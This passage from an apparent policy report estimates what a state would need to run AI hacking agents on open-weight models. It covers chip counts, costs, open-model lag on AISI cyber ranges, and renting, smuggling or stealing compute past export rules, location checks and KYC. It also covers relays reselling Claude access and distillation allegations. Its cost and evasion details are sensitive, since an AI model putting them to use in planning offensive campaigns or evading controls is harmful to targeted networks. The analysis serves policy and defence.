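The smallest workable set, eight B300s, costs $320,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 a chip, not counting the rest of the server. Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, or about $46,000 for a 30-day month. Any government can afford that. A sanctioned government may have to use whatever older chips it can get, and would then need more of them. Russia disclosed roughly 4,500 A100s in 2021. At 32 chips a copy, they would hold about 140 copies of Kimi K3, compared with 250 if the model's 1.4 terabytes were the only constraint, and engineers might have to adapt the software to run on them.

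A small installation is fast enough for one agent. In vLLM's tests on eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, Kimi K3 generated 111 tokens a second for a single user, and 331 with a helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check. If an agent writes one token for every 99 it reads, an attempt using 100 million tokens involves writing a million. That takes two and a half hours at the slower speed, plus time for reading and waiting on tools.

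### Many agents at once

The leftover memory has to hold each agent's intermediate results, which limits how many agents can share one copy of the model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that when this memory runs out, the system moves the data to slower memory and then to disk, and the agents have to wait.

Kimi K3 has an unusual design that saves some of this space, because most of its layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of a record that grows with every token. But an operator who wants to reuse earlier work has to save copies of that summary at intervals, so in practice the memory still grows during long conversations, which hacking agents have.

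Linking more chips together helps more than adding separate servers, because the linked chips can share one copy of the weights. Take 10 gigabytes of working memory for each agent, a figure chosen only for illustration:

agents = (total memory − 1.56 TB) ÷ 10 GB

A server with eight B300s has room for about 74 agents, so eight separate servers, with 64 chips in all, have room for about 590. If the 64 chips instead share a single copy of the model, they have room for nearly 1,700. The advantage is smaller in practice because real systems duplicate some data, but it helps explain why Moonshot, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, recommends groups of 64 or more accelerators. Sixty-four B300s would cost about $2.6 million.

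Sharing also uses more of the chips' arithmetic capacity. With one user, the eight GB300s each produced about 14 tokens a second, or 41 with the helper model. vLLM reports more than 2,000 a second per chip in a setup that serves many users, although the two measurements may count tokens slightly differently. But each user waits longer, and the links between chips can become a bottleneck. A state that buys individual accelerators on the black market also needs the fast networking equipment that connects them.

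Even in the efficient arrangement, a small group of chips can support a minor hacking power's steady campaign but not a surge against thousands of targets. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, close to the 100 billion assumed in the worked example for 10,000 intrusion attempts. At the speeds in that example, 64 H100-class chips could complete about 1,600 attempts a month if they ran efficiently, or 160 at a tenth of that speed. B300s are several times faster.

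### How many months behind

Researchers describe the remaining weakness of open and Chinese models as a lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open or Chinese model that performs as well.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, April 2026 | Chinese models against American | About 7 months |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Open models against closed, on cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
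| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, on short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5, on simulated networks | 4 months to release, 5 to published weights |

The estimates agree fairly well, given how different their methods were. IAPS's figure implied that China would match Mythos Preview by November 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out that month. But AISI's test covers attacks on simulated networks, not the search for unknown flaws that made Mythos Preview famous.

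How far open-weight models lag depends more on the kind of task than on whose estimate one uses. For its July comparison, AISI used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on these at every level of difficulty. Both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were further behind on long attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it scored below a model released seven months earlier. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and it could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of what they were doing during a long attack. A state could partly fix the second problem with a better scaffold. AISI did not tune its setup for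 the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The gap in capability between models can also change while the lag in months stays the same. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in July, just ahead of February's Claude Opus 4.6 (about 16) and behind April's Mythos Preview (22), which is a lag of three to five months. But the leading American models had improved so quickly that they had by then reached 28.5 steps, more than 11 ahead of Kimi K3. AISI concluded in December that the lag had broadly held while the ability of open models had risen.

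That rise is what matters most to someone defending a hospital. December's open model can, at least sometimes, get through a network with basic protections. A year earlier, no model of any kind had completed even the unprotected network.

### What a lag is worth when defenders patch

How many flaws are left for an attacker who gets an equally good open model months later depends on how quickly users install the repairs. Suppose that fixes are ready on the day the closed model appears, and that each month a fixed share of the remaining vulnerable machines gets them:

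| Share of vulnerable machines fixed each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 6 per cent | 1 per cent | Almost none |
| 10 per cent | 66 per cent | 48 per cent | 35 per cent |

An organisation that patches quickly is nearly safe from these flaws by the time the open model arrives, whether the lag is four months or ten. At an organisation that patches slowly, a four-month lag leaves about twice as many machines vulnerable as a ten-month lag. Most of the industrial operators in the survey that IAPS cites patch slowly. In practice, fixes also take time to write, which leaves less of the lag for installing them.

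An attacker with the weaker model doesn't have to find the flaw either, because the published fix reveals it, but still has to write an exploit. ExploitBench tests much the same skill. Kimi K3 never took over V8 there, which is reassuring for people who update their browsers late, though V8 is an unusually hard target. The December range results do not settle whether K3.1 Pro can take over V8.

For many intrusions, it hardly matters that open-weight models lag behind frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run campaigns so far have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Finding these doesn't require a frontier model, and an open model that can try a thousand networks will get into the poorly secured ones. The lag protects targets that have already fixed their easy weaknesses, such as a well-run ministry or a browser maker, and these are usually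 the targets an espionage service wants.

### Whether the supply will last

Almost all of the strong open-weight models in these tests are Chinese, so states that rely on them depend on decisions by a few Chinese companies and the Chinese government. The companies have become more careful. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company wanted to test the model and strengthen its safeguards first. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of four months or more, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards once they are released.

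Beijing could further restrict the supply of open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption covers Kimi K3 and other models already online, which no government could recall anyway. The licensing rules matter more for future supply, because a new model is not public until its developer releases it, and officials can refuse even a simplified licence.

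The draft would restrict the deployment of controlled models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If China tightened the rules on weights, a Russian or Iranian unit could still use a Chinese model on the developer's servers, but it would have to show its prompts to a Chinese company. Beijing might find that arrangement attractive because it could monitor these users and cut off their access, as Washington can with users of American models.

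Chinese developers have so far kept releasing open-weight models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights some weeks after the draft appeared, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Woodward and Rogoyski think the policy might change if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. They also report that in July the United States considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. Such a rule would bind American companies and perhaps allied ones, but it would not stop Iran from downloading the models.

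A halt to new open-weight releases would affect states unequally. China's security services could presumably still get models from the companies that make them. Russia, Iran and North Korea would have only the last versions they had downloaded. Those versions would keep working against neglected networks for years, but they would become less effective against well-defended targets as defenders fixed more vulnerabilities. None of the three states has shown that it can train a replacement.

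## Computing power obtained abroad: rented, smuggled and stolen

A state that has downloaded a good model but has too few chips to run it can rent accelerators abroad, smuggle them in, or hijack someone else's cloud account. Most of the public evidence on renting and smuggling concerns Chinese companies that want to train commercial models. A hacking unit could use the same channels and would need only a tiny fraction of the chips, though it would have much more to hide.

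### Renting chips in third countries

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced Nvidia chips that they could not legally buy. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, gave its opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this reading, an export happens when hardware or code leaves the country, and a customer who sends a job to a data centre gets back only the result.

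Google and Microsoft openly used this freedom to offer Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, as Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*. Demand grew after April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies that trained models in South-East Asia, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, which cites the Financial Times. Tencent gained access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider, Datasection, without breaking the rules at the time, according to the OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025).

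Some of these deals are large. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance plans to use these chips through Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian firm. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the full deployment would equal more than 80,000 H100s, roughly the size of Huawei's Horinger site in August. Aolani told the newspaper that it was then running only about $100 million worth of hardware, or 4 per cent of the planned total.

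Renting abroad and smuggling can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. American authorities suspect that it also diverted chips to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the company's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. If investigating a customer of that size can take two years, a customer with four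 servers has little reason to expect attention.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule took effect that narrows the freedom to rent. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100:

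990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

About 330 B200s reach the same total. ByteDance's plan in Malaysia exceeds the rule's limit roughly a hundredfold. A hacking unit could easily stay under the limit, because 390 H100-class chips can complete 10,000 intrusion attempts in a month if they run efficiently. At a tenth of that speed per chip, 760 chips would still complete about 1,900.

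BIS set the threshold with training in mind. The rule's stated aim, quoted by CyberScoop, is to stop companies from "countries of concern" using American chips to train advanced models. The provisions on customers' identities matter more for hacking. Data centres that serve companies in the embargoed countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News, and must look for both direct and indirect ownership. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

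The rule also adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, and it applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Suppliers now need a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion, although buyers with American parent companies are exempt. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The main threat is therefore to their supply of new chips, which may not concern a small operator that already has enough.

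Any check on ownership is weak against front companies. An honest data centre may accept one that is registered in a third country and whose real controller appears in no document. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended a rule that would extend its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary with a new name can often buy what its parent cannot. Even with the rule in force, a security service would presumably keep its own name, and that of any listed firm, off the share register.

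### Know-your-customer checks for cloud companies

American cloud companies have no comprehensive duty to identify their foreign customers. The Biden administration proposed one in January 2024, along with a duty to report foreign customers' large training runs, but left office without completing it. The January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China imposes a narrower requirement that applies only to buyers of those chips. They must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

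Congress has several proposals. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access, so that officials could regulate renting chips as well as supplying them. The much milder Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Support for tighter chip controls grew in both parties after the Megaspeed affair, but China may retaliate. Its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS announced the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

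Identity checks would probably catch few hackers in advance. A front company that rents 32 H100s for $46,000 a month looks like any small start-up, and Recorded Future (2026) found that attackers were already registering their own legitimate cloud accounts to use in attacks. The checks are more useful afterwards, because they give investigators a name, a payment and a date. They also slow down a state that has to set up a new front for each operation. However, they take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and a voluntary scheme depends on companies reporting their own paying customers.

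### Smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling have wide ranges because successful smugglers leave few records. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024. Its median of about 140,000 was 6 per cent of the inference capacity China acquired that year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, the figure used earlier for China's stock, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is the best supported, because indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

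Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $40,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 accelerators. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

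BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* and *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for tracking chips, describe a series of cases that American prosecutors have brought. The table gives the prosecutors' allegations.

| Date | Accused | Goods | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two Chinese nationals in California | Nvidia GPUs, shipped from October 2022 to July 2025 | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia |
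| March 2026 | A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues | Servers, in a $2.5 billion scheme | False documents, and dummy equipment shown to auditors |
| March 2026 | One Hong Kong and two US citizens | 750 servers worth about $170 million | False statements that the servers were not for China |
| October 2026 | The owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business | More than $300 million of servers | False end-user paperwork, with shipment through Malaysia and Singapore |

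Prosecutors have found the big schemes late. In the first case the shipments lasted almost three years, and investigators generally work out what happened from shipping and payment records months or years later, according to *5G CATS*. BIS has also been short of money. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that stopping even a small fraction of the illegal trade would justify a larger budget for the agency.

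A hacking unit's purchase would be much smaller than any of these. If each of the 750 servers held eight accelerators, that scheme involved 6,000, fifteen times as many as 10,000 attempts a month would require. One copy of Kimi K3 needs four such servers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that ordinary accelerators such as H100s and H200s are portable enough to smuggle, unlike some specialised designs such as Cerebras' WSE-3.

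Almost all the public smuggling cases concern China, the country that least needs smuggled chips for hacking. A buyer in Iran or North Korea could use the same methods, but sellers would face more risk and sanctions would make payment harder. A few servers could reach either country without visibly changing trade data, so the lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that none have.

### Checking where a chip is

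Export controls apply when a company sells or ships a chip, and afterwards nobody outside the buyer's data centre normally knows where it is. Several proposals would change that by making the chip prove its location. In the most common design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

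maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. The method shows which region a chip is in but is less reliable near borders, so it could distinguish Malaysia from Beijing more easily than Hong Kong from Shenzhen. *5G CATS* proposes using mobile networks instead.

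Lawmakers and industry have both taken up the idea. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists publications reporting that Nvidia had built location software by December 2025 and that a House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026.

Nvidia has resisted mandatory controls in its hardware. In 2025 it argued that a remote off-switch would give hackers a way to attack every customer, and that summer Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible backdoors in the H20. A location check doesn't require an off-switch, but foreign buyers may not trust that distinction, and some would choose Huawei. Lohn accepts that location checks have disadvantages and that smugglers may find ways around them, but he thinks the chips are valuable enough to justify some sacrifice.

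Regular location checks would be a serious nuisance for a company with 10,000 smuggled chips, but a secret service could keep its machines off the internet, as it probably would anyway. If the chips did not respond, the seller would know that they were missing but not where they were. The seller might also find it hard to distinguish a missing batch of 32 chips from equipment that had broken or gone into storage. Location checks would reveal nothing about a hacking unit that rents its computing, because the chips would be at the location listed in their paperwork, in Malaysia or Japan.

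### Stealing

Suspected state hackers have already used stolen computing to run AI. A Google Threat Intelligence Group report published on 8 September 2026, covering the second quarter of the year, described open-weight models running inside cloud environments that intruders had broken into, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group that it links to China. "UNC" is Google's label for a cluster of activity that it has not yet firmly tied to a known organisation.

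*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UNC6508 has attacked North American universities, medical centres and military research bodies since 2023. The group stayed undetected in some networks for more than a year, and it also looked for proprietary AI research. It therefore had long experience of hiding in organisations that own a lot of computing power.

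China has domestic computing power equivalent to millions of accelerators, so a group working for Beijing probably did not run models in its victims' clouds because of a chip shortage. It more likely wanted privacy, since this kept its prompts away from commercial AI providers. A contractor might also have wanted to save money, or might have lacked easy access to the government's chips.

Only the victim and its cloud company can detect such work. Ticong suggests that organisations try to trace any unexplained GPU use to a known project and owner, and treat whatever they cannot trace as a possible break-in as well as a billing problem. This is hard in a research institute, where scientists start large jobs at odd hours and costs vary from month to month.

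Larger models make the theft of computing power easier to detect. A copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s would add about $1,500 a day to the victim's bill at Hyperstack's price, which many finance departments would question. A small model on one or two accelerators costs perhaps $50 to $100 a day and could pass for a student's experiment. Theft therefore suits weaker models and short jobs. The intruder also leaves more behind, and investigators who find the machines in time may recover the model, the tools and some of the agents' notes, all of which a spy service would want to keep secret.

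In April 2026, a different attacker broke in using an access token that the victim had left exposed, in the intrusion that SecurityBrief described. This approach was more conspicuous because a request for more chips goes to the cloud company, which can ask why a customer suddenly wants them. UNC6508's activity shows no such obvious opportunity for questions. The April attacker may have been an ordinary criminal, since criminals have stolen cloud computing to mine cryptocurrency for years.

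### Which way suits a secret operation

The costs below are based on Hyperstack's rental price of $2 an hour per chip and the price per server in the $170 million smuggling case, assuming eight chips per server. Smugglers would add their own margin.

| | One copy of Kimi K3 for a month (32 H100s) | 10,000 attempts in a month (390 H100s) | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | $46,000 | $560,000 | The cloud company and the government where it operates |
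| Smuggled | $900,000 to buy | $11 million to buy | Sellers, shippers and customs officers, until delivery |
| Stolen | $46,000, charged to the victim | $560,000, charged to the victim | The victim and its cloud company |

Renting suits commercial training better than smuggling or theft does, so the new American rule could hurt such training. Theft is useless for this purpose because the owner of a $2.5 billion cluster would notice if it were stolen.

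For a secret service with time to prepare, a few smuggled servers are probably the best choice. They cost about as much as renting for 20 months, but once they are delivered, no outsider can see or stop the work. The service can also test and isolate them, and use them for many operations. The danger comes during the purchase, before any operation has begun. If an informant or a customs officer exposes the shipment, the service loses money and perhaps a front company.

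Renting is better for a single operation at short notice, or for a contractor without a secure building. But the cloud company can close the account at any time, and it keeps records that a court or a foreign intelligence agency may later obtain. Stolen computing costs the thief least but is the least reliable, because the victim may switch it off mid-operation. It suits groups like UNC6508 that have already broken in and can treat the computing as an extra.

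Making 10,000 attempts in one night remains difficult by any of these routes. It takes about 18,000 chips, which would cost about $510 million to buy at the same server price, and a request to rent that many would stand out at any provider. Foreign computing can therefore let Iran or North Korea use AI steadily for hacking, but it is much less likely to let either match China or the United States in a crisis.

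### What a host country owes its neighbours

If a hacking unit rents chips in Malaysia for an attack that Malaysia neither ordered nor knew about, international law does not hold Malaysia responsible for the attack merely because the chips were there. Malaysia may still have a duty to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose from mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

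Governments disagree about how far this binds them in cyberspace. A United Nations expert group adopted a version of it in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm. A successor group explained in 2021 that a state need not monitor everything on its networks, but should take reasonable steps once it knows of a wrongful operation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers, treats the duty as binding if an operation has serious adverse consequences for another state. France, the Netherlands and Japan accept such a legal duty. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet established one specific to cyberspace, and the United States has not accepted one.

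Even a binding duty applies only if the operation violates the victim's rights, and it is uncertain whether espionage does. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments by how they treat an intrusion that causes no damage. France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access by a state as a breach of sovereignty. Japan and most Western countries see a breach only if there is physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing to a position, partly because both want freedom to spy.

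Suppose AI agents running on rented chips in Malaysia copy files from a foreign ministry. France would say Malaysia must act once it learns of this. If the ministry were British, Britain would find it hard to demand the same without abandoning its position on sovereignty. If the agents instead ruined a supermarket's refrigerated stock, the damage would meet most governments' test, and the dispute would be about whether the harm was serious enough and what Malaysia could reasonably have done.

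A host country usually has some power to intervene. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to make data centres on their territory disclose data or change their operations. Malaysia has required permits for the export or onward shipment of high-performance American chips since July 2025, although these permits do not help identify who rents the chips. The greater difficulty is learning of an attack in time. An AI agent can finish an attack overnight, while a request between governments may take weeks. The victim may also see only the home routers that carried the traffic and never learn which country's chips ran the model. By the time a warning arrives, the host can usually only close the account, preserve the records and pass on what it finds.

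The consequences are worse for a host that knowingly helps. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for knowingly assisting another state's unlawful act. If a host only fails in a binding duty to act, the injured state can still take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, taken to make the host comply. If the host has breached no duty, the injured state can use only lawful pressure, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats.

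Hosting can also carry a physical risk. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Governments that want to attract foreign data centres therefore have a practical reason to ask who the customers are, even if they reject a legal duty to find out.

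## Reaching restricted models through resellers

A state that has neither the chips nor a good enough model can send its requests to an American model through someone else's account, and the American company supplies the computing. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer Claude or ChatGPT in mainland China, but thousands of relays, also called transfer stations, forward Chinese customers' requests to these services. Most of these customers seem to be developers and small companies who want good models cheaply. Several Chinese AI companies have also used relays to copy American models, but there is much less evidence that state hackers have used relays.

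### How the trade works

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a supply chain that begins with merchants who sell bulk-registered accounts and payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. Account pools combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts and shift work to the others when a provider closes one. Relays buy access from the pools and resell it to the public through Chinese-language websites, with invoices and customer support. Many operators run both a pool and a relay. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that Lenhard's main source was a single Chinese forum thread, so the anonymous boasts there of a trade worth billions of yuan deserve little weight. Other reporting supports Lenhard's general description of the market.

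Chinese resellers offer American models fairly openly. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building resell them, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take yuan through WeChat or Alipay. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that the leading reseller of Claude has made more than 50,000 sales. One relay, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses.

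Opening a relay takes little money because free software handles the accounts, customers and billing. Companies also use this software legitimately to manage their own AI accounts. With so few barriers, the market filled up quickly. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a Chinese business report, found that margins exceeded 50 per cent and sales agents earned commissions of 20 to 40 per cent, but that a price war was driving small operators out. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched a relay on 1 May 2026 and said within a week that it had 1.7 million registered users.

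### Why relays can undercut official prices

Lenhard found a package that offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At about 7 yuan to the dollar:

425 yuan ÷ 7 ≈ $61

$61 ÷ $3,333 ≈ 1.8 per cent of the official price

One relay charges 0.13 yuan for one dollar's credit, a discount of about 98 per cent. Lenhard gives the rate as $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, but that would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic. Among the 49 relays he tracks, the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94 to 98 per cent. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found Claude selling for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. These figures come from the cheap end of the market, so the usual discount is probably smaller.

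An attempt on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at the official price. It would cost $8.50 at a tenth of that price and about $1.55 at the rate in Lenhard's example, provided the relay really supplied Opus.

Some of the savings come from reselling access that the provider priced for someone else. Operators collect free trial credits and discounts meant for start-ups, and employees of large technology companies quietly resell tokens that their employers get very cheaply. Operators also split subscriptions among customers. A flat monthly fee is profitable for a provider because most subscribers don't use their full allowance, but a relay can use all of it by sharing it among many customers. If 20 people share a $200-a-month subscription, each one costs the relay $10 a month.

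Resellers also sell stolen access. Some operators pay with stolen cards, and others buy stolen keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals search public code, mobile apps and hacked computers for these keys and sell them through brokers to resellers, who use each one at the owner's expense until its allowance runs out. SecurityBrief reported that underground prices for AI accounts had more than doubled during 2026, which Google attributed to rising demand.

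A relay can also save money by passing off a cheaper model as the one the customer requested. In March 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 services. They sent each one test prompts and compared the answers statistically with those of the advertised model, according to the blogger gogoduck912. Customers who asked for Claude Opus often got one of Anthropic's cheaper models, or a Chinese one such as Qwen or GLM, labelled as Opus, Devtake reported. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group whose "discounted Claude" was another company's model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

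Relay operators can also sell the prompts and responses that pass through their servers. A record of a good model solving a hard problem is useful training data, so a relay that loses money on access may make it back by selling transcripts.

### Counting relays and payments

The security company Team Cymru made the best-known count of relays by scanning the internet for servers that run the software. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the count later grew to more than 80,000. This increase doesn't show that the market grew sevenfold, because the later count includes relays found by further searching. There are probably far fewer businesses than relays, since one operator can run many servers.

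Of the first 10,867 relays, 9,456 ran the newer of two related programs and 1,353 ran the older one. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no company hosted more than about 11 per cent of them, so putting pressure on one or two companies would do little.

The researchers also measured traffic to 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong sent these relays about 14 terabytes and received more than 7 terabytes. Seventeen of the relays connected directly to Anthropic, sending about 81 gigabytes and receiving 1.4 gigabytes. If all 81 gigabytes were plain text, they would amount to roughly 20 billion tokens, enough for 200 of AISI's 100-million-token attempts.

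Agents normally send much more than they receive because they resend their notes and files at every step, so sending 58 times as much is not by itself suspicious. Team Cymru could not read the prompts, so it could not distinguish between distillation, programming and hacking.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 per cent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above normal in the days after American companies launched new models. This suggests that customers want the latest models quickly, though Chainalysis says its data cannot confirm the cause. The services also take ordinary money, including through WeChat and Alipay. Those payments do not appear on a public blockchain, so cryptocurrency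 data show only part of the market.

### The September 2026 advisory

In September, the US electronic intelligence agency (the NSA), the civilian cyberdefence agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024.

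According to the advisory, the companies sent requests to the American developers directly and through cloud hosts, aggregators that offer many models in one place, and relays. They spread the work over several of these routes and switched automatically when a provider blocked one. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

The agencies judged that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed it, and it is easy to believe. Relays advertise openly in China, and in June China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about them. The warning shows that officials knew Chinese developers were reaching foreign models this way, but not that they knew which companies were distilling those models.

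Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. The error doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about which models were used to train which others.

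Anthropic published its own figures the same month. They cover only Claude, and the last column assumes that activity continued throughout each period.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
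| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused two companies of getting transcripts of other people's conversations. It said SenseTime bought them from data vendors, which had collected them through relays and other intermediaries, while MiniMax set up its own relay behind a shell company. That relay offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and none of MiniMax's, so Anthropic concluded that MiniMax ran it to collect training data.

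These are a competitor's accusations, and outsiders cannot check the counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank study, treats Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations for the same reason. It adds that the existence of a relay does not prove that its customers are distilling.

### From temporary access to a lasting model

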